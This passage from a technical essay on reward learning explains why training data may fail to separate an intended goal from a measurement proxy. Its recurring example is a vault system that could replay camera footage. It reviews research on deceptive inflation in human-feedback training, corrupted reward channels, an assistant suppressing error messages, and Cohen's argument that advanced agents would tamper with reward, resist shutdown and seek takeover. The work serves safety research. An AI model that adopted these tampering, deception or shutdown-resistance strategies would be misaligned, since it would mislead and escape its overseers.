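The lemma also applies when the possible states stay the same and only their probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to a good state 60% of the time in training and 50% in deployment, and to a bad state otherwise. Rewards of 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one average 0.6 in training and 0.5 in deployment. Rewards of 5 and −6 also average 0.6 in training, but −0.5 in deployment. The observer can't tell these rewards apart, even though the training runs contain both states. A designer with a label for each state could, because the labels would show the values 1 and 0. An observer can therefore lack full overlap even when a designer has it.

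Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Two rewards can both favour moving right on this grid, yet when it stops being slippery, one still favours moving right and the other favours moving left. They also prove that however small the change in the environment, some pairs of indistinguishable rewards end up as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows.

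The result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out about an earlier version. It also shows only which rewards remain possible, and rewards like 5 and −6 may be implausible on other grounds. Skalse and Abate find the ambiguity harmless for two standard models of noisy choice if the environment does not change and the observer has the right model of how the system chooses, because every remaining reward then ranks all policies in the same order.

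### Two causal models with the same rewards

Zhang and colleagues construct two models that a learner cannot distinguish by rewards alone. Both have two variables, U and Y, which start at 0, and the reward is Y. In one model, an action sets Y to 1 directly. In the other, the action sets U to 1, and Y then copies U. Every policy earns the same sequence of rewards in both models, so the learner cannot infer from rewards which variable the action changes directly.

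Another pair of models has a variable Y and a readout R that always matches it. In one model the action sets Y and R copies Y, while in the other the action sets R and Y copies R. Both variables equal 1 after the action in either model, so even someone who observes both variables cannot tell the models apart.

The hypotheses within each pair differ in mechanism but not in utility, since the reward is Y under both hypotheses in the first pair. Those hypotheses differ in which variable an action changes, whereas the ones in the vault example differ in which variable determines the label. The same proof covers both cases because it requires only that two hypotheses produce identical data and imply different answers to some question.

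The remedies differ, however. In the vault, a policy that enters D earns different rewards under u_O and u_M, so new behaviour can separate the two goals. In the pair with U and Y, new behaviour helps only if the learner observes U as well as the reward.

### Does a preference for simple goals break the tie?

When several functions fit the data equally well, a training procedure still returns one of them. Which one depends on the procedure's *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some functions over others. If this bias favours u_O, the network may well learn u_O even though α = 0.

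A learner's inductive bias can favour one of the two goals, but the training data don't contribute to that preference. Suppose a learner halves the prior probability of a goal for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the measurement goal u_M takes ten bits fewer than the outcome goal u_O. The odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of u_M both before and after training. Whether u_M is simpler depends on how the network represents the vault. If the network receives the camera's pixels, checking for a diamond in the picture may be easier than working out from all the sensors whether one is in the room.

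Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rewards learnt in one environment and used in another. They write that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learnt reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias. A bias towards simplicity does not reliably favour the intended answer either. Skalse and Abate cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) on learning a person's reward and decision process together from behaviour. In that setting, a bias towards joint simplicity always allows degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but fail to recover what the person wants.

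A designer may still have good reasons to trust a particular bias. For example, it may have led to the right goal in other tasks where the outcome and the measurement differed. These reasons come from outside the training data, and the designer cannot test them by measuring performance on the training distribution.

### Is staying out of D evidence?

An observer can sometimes learn a lot from a system that never enters D. In the vault example, once the engineers have given the system access to the video feed, its best plan is to replay old footage under u_M and to lock the doors under u_O. If the system picks its best plan 90% of the time and each of the other two plans 5% of the time, locking the doors has a probability of 0.9 under u_O and 0.05 under u_M. A single night of locked doors therefore multiplies the odds in favour of u_O by 18, even though the system has not entered D.

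This is correct, and it doesn't contradict the proof. The proof assumes that the utility affects the data only through the labels, but a system's goal also affects which states it visits. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for optimal policies. The reward in states that a system could have reached but did not can vary greatly, as long as it doesn't make a detour to those states worthwhile.

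The strength of the evidence depends on the observer's reasons for thinking that a system with u_M would have behaved differently. The system must have been able to replay the footage, known that it could, and had something to gain by doing so. If locking the doors protected the diamond every time, a system with u_M would get a perfect picture whether it locked them or replayed the footage, so it might lock them. It might also lock them if it expected the guards to catch it tampering and replace it.

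The argument doesn't help the designer. Suppose an earlier system generated all the training runs and never used its access to the feed. Its restraint is evidence about its own goal, but the guard's labels are still 1 when the diamond is both present and visible and 0 when it is neither, so they fit u_O and u_M equally well.

### Can internal activations settle it?

Researchers who can inspect a network can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, as well as its behaviour. The activations may well differ between a network that has learned u_O and one that has learned u_M. Whether this difference helps identify which goal a network has learned depends on who is trying to identify it.

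The trained network can't help a designer find the correct utility. Its weights are computed from the training data and some random numbers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum error for estimates made from the data also applies to estimates made from anything computed this way. A network trained on labels that cannot separate u_O from u_M therefore cannot separate them either.

The activations are new information for an observer, and the proof does not rule out that they reveal which goal the network has learned. But reading them is difficult. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. To build a probe for whether the diamond is in the vault, they would label each training state with o. But o = m in all of those states, so a probe for whether the camera shows a diamond would have the same labels. The two-hypothesis proof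 therefore applies to the probe too, and the data do not determine which of the two facts it will track in D.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, to identify which mechanism was at work in artificial tasks. They used twelve families of tasks for training and six others for testing. A linear probe on the last layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.958 on mechanisms like those in training, but only 0.583 when the delay between an action and its effect had changed. A nonlinear probe fell from 0.944 to 0.250. The experiment shows that a probe can do very well on familiar cases and badly on new ones, but it does not directly test the vault problem, because the change was to timing and did not involve a faulty measurement.

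Another part of the experiment is more like the vault case. A rule based on paired evidence identified every changed delay, but it also accepted 94.4% of synchronised readouts as the real target, when they only copied it. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 5.6% with a filter that rejects a suspected readout unless some intervention makes it differ from the variable it copies. For the diamond and its picture, D would have to include such an intervention.

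## Why overlap is not enough when labels follow the measurement

A designer can fill the empty cells by staging thefts with doctored pictures, but someone still has to label them. A guard who opens the vault labels such a theft 0. A labeller who only watches the camera labels it 1, and labels a safe diamond behind a broken camera 0. Every label the second labeller adds in D is evidence against u_O and for u_M.

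Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training examples lie in D, and that a labeller who sees only the camera's picture makes a typing error in one label out of ten. The designer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of u_O and assumes that the labels follow the correct utility apart from typing errors. Nine of the ten labels in D match the picture and one does not. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of u_M by 9 and the exception divides them by 9, so the designer ends with odds of about 4.8 million to 1 in favour of u_M. With no examples in D, the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1 in favour of u_O.

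The estimator correctly captures how the labels depend on the picture. The designer's mistake is to assume that the labels show the correct utility. The transplant study could go wrong in the same way, even if positivity and exchangeability hold. Suppose a clerk records every transplant patient as a survivor without checking. The formula then gives a risk of death of 0 with the transplant and 0.5 without it, so an operation that has no effect appears to prevent every death. In addition to the usual conditions, the recorded response has to be the one the researchers are asking about.

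Mixing labellers doesn't necessarily help. If the guard labels 30% of the examples in D, the camera watcher labels the rest, and nobody records who labelled what, most labels in D match the picture and the estimator still selects u_M. If the designer knows which labels came from the guard, those labels alone can rule out u_M. The relevant overlap rate is therefore the share of examples that lie in D and have a reliable label.

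### Evaluators who allow for what they cannot see

A more careful labeller would allow for the possibility that the picture is false. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such a labeller in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a system to maximise the predicted reward. Their evaluator sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always looks the same to the evaluator, training favours the policy whose runs look best on average, even with unlimited comparisons.

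Suppose an evaluator believes the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.9 when the camera shows it and 0.1 when it doesn't. Locking the doors kept the diamond safe and visible 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Leaving the doors open and replaying old footage shows a diamond every time, so it scores 0.9, although the diamond is safe only 20% of the time. Replaying footage still scores higher if the evaluator only becomes more suspicious of the picture. If the 0.9 drops to 0.5, locking the doors scores 0.34 and replaying footage scores 0.5.

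The evaluator would have to know which plan the system was following. An evaluator who knew about the replayed footage would believe the diamond was there with probability 0.2 and score the plan at 0.2. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment works values policies correctly on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

They distinguish two ways in which a policy can look good at the expense of its true value:

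- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy looks better to the evaluator than a reference policy and also makes the evaluator overestimate its runs by more.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy makes the evaluator underestimate its runs by less but has a lower true value than the reference.

Replaying the footage is deceptive inflation relative to locking the doors, because the average overestimate rises from 0.04 to 0.72. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an assistant that installs a software package and prints a long log the user doesn't want, because a silent installation might look like no installation. They prove that if a policy looks optimal to the evaluator but isn't, it must show at least one of these faults relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't also look optimal to the evaluator.

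Even if the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, the evaluator's comparisons can't separate the outcome goal from the measurement goal, however many mismatched examples they cover. Suppose the designer knows that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Under u_O, the evaluator's expected utility is 0.9 when the camera shows a diamond and 0.1 when it does not. A utility that is 0.9 in both states where the camera shows a diamond and 0.1 in both states where it does not gives the same expected utilities, and therefore the same comparisons. But this second utility equals 0.8 · u_M + 0.1, so it ranks every policy exactly as u_M does.

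Lang and colleagues generalise this. Let B be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible run, and let G be the list of the runs' true values. Comparisons determine B · G up to a constant. Another list of values, G + G′, produces the same comparisons if B · G′ = 0. The *ambiguity* is the set of all such G′ that some reward on states could produce. Unlike potential shaping, adding a G′ from this set can change which policy is best.

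The ambiguity disappears in the example with the unwanted log. The only adjustments that would leave the comparisons unchanged cannot come from a reward that adds up over states, so the feedback determines the values of the runs. The ambiguity remains when an assistant can suppress error messages while installing a graphics package. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the values with and without suppression, and the reward for suppressing errors could be very high.

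Lang and colleagues tested these examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard training led to a suboptimal policy in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the fourth, the learner still suppressed the error messages. The tests support the theory, but they used tiny environments in which the simulated evaluator's beliefs were known exactly.

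Real evaluators' beliefs are harder to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. A labeller who doesn't know that the system can write to the video feed has little reason to doubt what the video shows. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that the designer's belief model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to *cover* the true one, meaning that it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback compatible with the true one. Any ambiguity that remains under the true model will also remain under a model that covers it.

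In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner, rather than the evaluator, sees only part of the state. Errors in the learner's model of its environment lead to errors in its beliefs about the state, and then in its estimate of the reward. A more accurate model reduces these errors, but it does not help a labeller who is watching replayed footage.

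### The corrupt-reward model

Labels can also go wrong without a mistaken evaluator, through a faulty sensor or a software bug. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all these cases with one model. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C_s turns it into the observed reward,

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

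and the agent sees only R̂(s). One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1. In a vault where the reward follows the camera, the corruption function for a theft with a doctored picture turns 0 into 1.

Two explanations fit everything an agent could observe in such a vault. Either the true reward is u_O and the states in D are corrupt, or the true reward is u_M and no state is corrupt. Under both explanations, the observed reward is f(m) in every state, so the agent cannot tell them apart even if it spends all its time in D. An estimator that assumes the labels are right assigns high probability to u_M, as in the example with ten mismatched labels, but one that allows for this corruption keeps its prior odds.

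Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* for the case where any reward function and any corruption function are possible. For each environment there is then a mirrored one with R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The two reversals cancel out, so the observed rewards are the same:

C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)).

The agent therefore behaves the same way in both environments. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

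The theorem measures performance by *regret*, which is the true reward the best policy would earn minus the true reward the agent earns. Suppose that over a hundred nights the best plan for the vault earns 60 and the worst earns 20. In the mirrored environment, where a missing diamond counts as success, those plans earn 40 and 80. An agent that earns G in the original environment earns 100 − G in the mirrored one. Its regrets are 60 − G and 80 − (100 − G) = G − 20, which add up to 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more. Applying the same argument to the environment with the largest possible regret shows that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

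The tie between u_O with corruption and u_M without it requires only that those two explanations be possible. It doesn't depend on the mirrored environment, which nobody setting up a vault would take seriously. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since unrestricted corruption removes every link between the observed and the true reward.

A learner needs information about how labels go wrong, as well as about where they might be wrong. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, claims that knowing where helps. It considers two worlds whose rewards differ on a set of hard cases, where feedback favours the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. The paper offers a bound on how many queries a learner needs if an oracle identifies the hard cases. But the better action also differs between the worlds. If feedback favours action A with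 probability 0.6 in the world where A is better, it also does so in the world where A is worse. The labels are therefore identical in the two worlds, and the proposed majority vote cannot distinguish them.

Everitt and colleagues show that limiting the amount of corruption isn't always enough either. They construct a class of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move to any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. The agent explores every state and settles in the one it expects to have the highest true reward. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward, 1/n, where n is the number of states at risk of corruption, while a state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent then loses 1 − 1/n at every step, or 0.9 if n = 10. This is a worst-case result, so an agent with a good prior could still do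 well in most environments it is likely to encounter.

### Decoupled feedback

In the standard setting, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state has a high observed reward, nothing the agent sees elsewhere contradicts that reward. Everitt and colleagues propose **decoupled feedback**, in which an agent can receive a report about one state's reward while in another. Their examples are stories about situations the agent is not in, the behaviour of an expert whose choices reflect which states are better, and occasional careful evaluations by a person.

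Their simplest case has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1. Suppose an ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. With decoupled feedback, the agent can get feedback on both states while in either one. If the feedback is (0, 1) in both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

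In general, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can hear about it from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption.
- The agent can hear about it from more than 2q states, so that the correct reports always outvote the false ones.

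An agent that estimates the true reward in this way has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time.

Both conditions assume that corruption depends on the agent's state when it receives a report, and that reports received in uncorrupted states are correct. Suppose the vault's system receives three reports about a past theft in which the recording was doctored. It receives each report in a different state, and its reward channel is faulty in one of them. The other two reports give the correct value of 0. But if all three reports come from people who watched the doctored recording, all three give 1, and the vote is also 1. Everitt and colleagues note that systematic misjudgements by a supervisor probably call for different assumptions. Decoupling protects a correct evaluation on its way to the agent, but someone still has to find out whether the diamond is there.

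### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what an advanced agent would conclude about where its reward comes from. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. In normal operation, two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees.

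The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't consider the proximal hypothesis far less plausible than the distal one from the start.
4. Testing them is cheap compared with the reward at stake.
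5. The agent's possible actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
6. If people try to stop it and it is possible for the agent to win that contest, a sufficiently advanced agent probably will.

The first four premises lead to an experiment in which the agent could hold a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. The reward is 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The agent has created overlap between the two numbers, but the feedback in the mismatched case comes through the camera.

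The last two premises connect this discovery to the danger. An agent whose goal is for the camera to record a 1 for as long as possible has a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper or switching the agent off. Cohen argues that even cutting the risk of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million would be worth a great deal of effort to such an agent, and that its best strategy would be to take over the world if it could. The argument depends on a long time horizon, because an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards gains little from experiments or lasting control.

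A guard who looks inside the vault can provide rewards that refute u_M, but a proximal hypothesis remains. Let y be the reward the agent receives, and let u_Y be the goal of maximising y. As long as every reward is correct, y = f(o), so the data cannot separate u_O from u_Y. If a reward is wrong, y differs from f(o), and the agent's experience favours u_Y. No reward can count against u_Y, because it would have to differ from itself. Cohen and colleagues say that "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that reward is about the sending of the reward itself.

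One interviewer suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this would require some signal to the agent, such as a button press. All the data would then fit the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Adding more exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and Cohen would like to see research on whether this could work.

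### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The main objection is that training a system with rewards needn't make reward its goal. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning agents do not, in general, optimise reward. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely if high rewards followed them and don't plan with a model of the environment. A network trained this way doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. If locking the doors led to high rewards, the network may simply have learned to lock doors.

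Cohen gives two replies. First, an agent that must work out what to do in new situations, such as a series of unfamiliar video games, has to treat something it observes, perhaps the score, as evidence about what it should do. Whatever it uses as evidence plays the role of reward in the argument, and the agent can tamper with it. Second, a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. Cohen accepts that a chess program may simply aim to win at chess. He describes this as a case where the third premise fails, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates the game.

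The restriction to model-free methods may matter less than it seems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a simple policy gradient method can train a network that models the environment and chooses actions to maximise reward, even though the training method does neither. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This supports part of Cohen's first premise. But a system can predict what will happen to the diamond and the camera without any belief about where its reward comes from, and it can have such a belief without caring about reward. *Two notions of a goal* takes the middle position that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but that reward does more than shape their dispositions.

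Another objection compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people make leaving more descendants their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world, however, can test a policy in situations that have not occurred yet. This reply is weaker for policy gradient training without such a model, which also learns only from the runs it receives, although those runs can far outnumber human generations.

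A system that stops receiving rewards after training cannot use the experiment with the paper to rule out a hypothesis. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some contexts, since they cannot correct a mistaken idea of their task.

These objections apply to Cohen's argument more than to the problem with the camera watcher. If the vault's system sometimes replays old footage during training and the labeller rewards it, policy gradient training makes replaying more likely, whether or not the network has any concept of reward. If no training run includes tampering, there is no tampering to reinforce, and the case for expecting it in deployment depends on how the network generalises.

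## How much rare divergences help

Suppose a guard opens the vault after every training run, so every label is reliable, and a few of the runs end in the divergence set D. The labels on those few runs now differ according to whether u_O or u_M is correct. How much this helps depends on the overlap rate α, the number of examples, and how well the training procedure uses the few examples in D.

### How many examples break the tie

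Take n independent examples with noiseless labels, and assume that u_O and u_M are equally likely beforehand. The chance of picking the wrong goal follows in three steps:

1. One example lies outside D with probability 1 − α, so all n of them do with probability (1 − α)ⁿ.
2. If they all lie outside D, the goals are still tied, and any choice between them is wrong half the time.
3. If at least one lies in D, its label fits only one of the goals, so the choice is right.

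The probability of error is therefore

(1 − α)ⁿ / 2.

For an error of 5%, (1 − α)ⁿ has to fall to 0.1, which takes about 2.3/α examples when α is small.

| Overlap rate α | Examples for a 5% error | Examples for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 1% | 230 | 390 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 3,900 |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | about 39,000 |
| 0 | no finite number | no finite number |

A sample large enough for a 5% error contains only two or three mismatches on average, however small α is, provided it is above 0. A smaller α requires a larger sample only because mismatches occur less often. With α = 0, the error stays at 1/2 for every n, as the two-hypothesis proof shows.

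Noisy labels raise the number of examples needed but don't change the pattern. Suppose the guard's labels in D are right only 75% of the time, and the designer knows this. One mismatch no longer shows which goal is right, so the designer must count the labels favouring each goal. The *Bhattacharyya bound* gives a sufficient number of examples. For each possible example, multiply its probability under u_O by its probability under u_M and take the square root. Let B be the sum of these square roots. After n examples, the best estimator's probability of error is at most Bⁿ/2.

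Outside D, labels have the same probabilities under both goals, so those examples contribute 1 − α to B. Inside D, a label has probability 0.75 under one goal and 0.25 under the other, so the two possible labels contribute α · 2√(0.75 · 0.25), or 0.866α. This makes B = 1 − 0.134α. With α = 1%, the bound falls to 5% at about 1,720 examples. The bound is loose, and calculating the error directly gives about 1,040. A sample of that size contains about ten mismatches, compared with two or three when the labels are perfect.

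### Overlap without a floor

A designer can use the formula to choose a sample size only if they know α, or at least a lower limit on it. A log of ten thousand examples with no mismatches suggests that α is below about 0.03%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one mismatch more than 95% of the time. But α could be one in a million, in which case another 23,000 examples would still leave an error of 49%. For any sample size, some positive α keeps the error close to 1/2. So if the designer knows only that α is above zero, the goal is identifiable, but no particular sample size guarantees a low error. This is a reason to require a probability of at least some ε, as Zivich and colleagues do, and not merely one above zero.

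The same problem can arise within a single study if the probability of treatment approaches zero for some patients. Zivich and colleagues warn that probabilities near zero make weighted averages unstable, and cite a 2010 paper by Khan and Tamer on **irregular identification**. In such cases the data determine the quantity of interest, but there can be so little evidence about part of the population that no estimator converges at the usual rate, at which quadrupling the sample halves the error.

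In a variant of the transplant study, suppose a health score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patient with score x goes without a transplant with probability x². Everyone with a score above zero has some chance of going without, so the average risk without surgery, E[Y⁰], is identifiable. But among n patients, the expected number who score below x and go without surgery is only nx³/3. With 3,000 patients, we expect just one such person with a score below 0.1, so the estimate of risk without surgery for that tenth of the population depends on about one patient. Unless we know something about how risk varies with health, E[Y⁰] remains uncertain by up to about 0.1.

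With 3 million patients, the thinly covered group shrinks to patients with scores below 0.01. A thousand times as much data reduces the uncertainty tenfold, whereas the usual rate would reduce it about 32-fold. Inverse probability weighting is limited in the same way, because its variance depends on the average of 1/x² over the population, which is infinite.

This difficulty doesn't arise if the designer only needs to choose between u_O and u_M, because any kind of mismatch separates them. It returns if the designer wants to know how a policy performs on average across many kinds of tampering, and the subtler kinds are increasingly rare in training. Some kinds may then have almost no data even when the overall α is adequate.

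### Why a trained system can still learn the wrong goal

The error formula describes an estimator that compares the two goals and fully accounts for every mismatch. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy until its average reward is high instead, and a policy can have a high average reward while failing in every rare case.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this as a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Their environments come in many versions, called levels, such as mazes with different layouts. Each has a true goal and a proxy goal:

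- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. (The *return* is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.)

A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Here α counts the levels in which the two goals could diverge, whereas the overlap rate counts the examples in which they do.

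Their first theorem concerns *maximum expected value*, the standard aim of maximizing average return on the training levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

In the proof, this policy follows the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Since distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, its average training loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

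For example, suppose the vault's system has access to the video feed on 1% of training nights and on every night after deployment. As before, locking the doors protects the diamond 60% of the time and replaying old footage only 20%. A system that replays footage whenever it can scores 0.4 lower than locking the doors on 1% of training nights, which lowers its average by 0.004. If training stops within 0.005 of the best average, it may well stop at this policy, which then scores 0.4 lower every night after deployment. This can happen even if the designer has a million reliable labels, ten thousand of them from nights with access to the feed, and no doubt that u_O is the correct utility.

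The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model the inductive bias that would make a network more or less likely to learn it. If training found the exact optimum, the policy would fail the test for any α above zero.

### Training for the worst regret

One response is to stop averaging over the training levels. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's own. *Minimax expected regret* looks for the policy whose largest regret, over every possible mix of levels, is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment:

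1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a largest regret of zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.
3. The deployment levels are one such mix, so the policy falls at most ε short there.

This guarantee does not depend on the overlap rate. In training, an algorithm called the adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. In the vault, it would pick only nights with access to the feed, where replaying footage has a regret of 0.4. The average loss during training would then be 0.4 instead of 0.004, which is large enough for training to correct. If the adversary falls short of the largest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens only to ε + η. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax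 optimum.

The guarantee is weaker if the system cannot observe which level it is in. Suppose two vaults look identical but need different doors locked, and locking the right one earns 1. The minimax policy chooses a door by coin flip, so its expected regret is 0.5 in each vault. If deployment involves only the first vault, always locking the right door for that vault would earn 1, so the minimax policy falls 0.5 short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that adds this gap to ε.

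It also matters that the adversary looks for high regret rather than low return, because the lowest returns come from levels that no policy can solve. When the same researchers trained against an adversary that minimised return in a maze with cheese, levels with unreachable cheese made up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most settings, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. A policy learns nothing from these levels about which goal to pursue.

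### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes with random walls. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, then tested the mouse on new levels from the distinguishing group. Ordinary training used *domain randomisation*, which draws each batch of levels from the fixed training mix.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Rare levels | α that ordinary training needed |
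|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese somewhere else | Around 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Around 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | Around 10% |

Below these thresholds, the mouse's true return on the rare levels fell, but its proxy return there stayed high. So it could still find its way around the maze, but it went to the wrong place. In earlier work on CoinRun, a simple video game, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough.

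These percentages are far higher than needed to choose between two goals. At the reported settings, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.56 million levels. With α = 1%, roughly 15,600 of them have the cheese placed at random, and ordinary training still failed in the corner maze. By the error formula, an ideal estimator would need 230 levels for a 5% error. The comparison slightly favors the estimator, because the mouse has to find the cheese before it receives any reward, whereas the formula assumes that every mismatch is labeled.

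More training helped a little. In the dish maze with α = 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower rates the benefit shrank, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how the maze is encoded in the network's input. In the main experiments with the dish, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low α. The 1% in the table comes from one network and one encoding, so a designer can't assume it applies to another system.

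The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels on which the current policy has high regret and train on those. One method, prioritised level replay, finds them by sampling from the training mix. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to levels in the collection, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Measuring regret requires the best possible return on each level. In some runs a graph algorithm calculated this return, and in others the adversary used the highest return so far on that level.

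In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the true goal at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with calculated returns was the most robust and did well in all three mazes at every positive α, down to one level in 100,000. Without calculated returns, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. The agent rarely got a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the best return recorded there was too low and these levels seemed to have little regret. The adversary therefore could not find the largest regret, as the theorem assumes it can.

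At α = 0, the original training mix contains no rare levels, so prioritised level replay has none to replay. The main version of ACCEL also fails, because its edits never move the cheese away from the corner or the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the mouse learned the true goal. This is compatible with the two-hypothesis proof, because the edits created the missing combinations, which gave the training levels the overlap that the original mix lacked, and the reward for reaching the cheese was still correct in them.

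Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, and they note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases. If the person supplying the rewards in the vault sees only the camera, replaying footage earns the highest possible reward and so has no regret. The adversary would instead pick nights when the diamond is safe but the picture could be better, and training on those nights would push the system further towards u_M.

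### Correlated qualities in text

Overlap can also be too small for language model training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a data set of prompts and responses with scores for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward of one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to generate preferences between pairs of responses. They gave the reward model the texts and the preferences but not the scores.

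Four training sets of 15,000 pairs differed in how strongly truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated. Each reward model was then tested on new pairs from the same distribution, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
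| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

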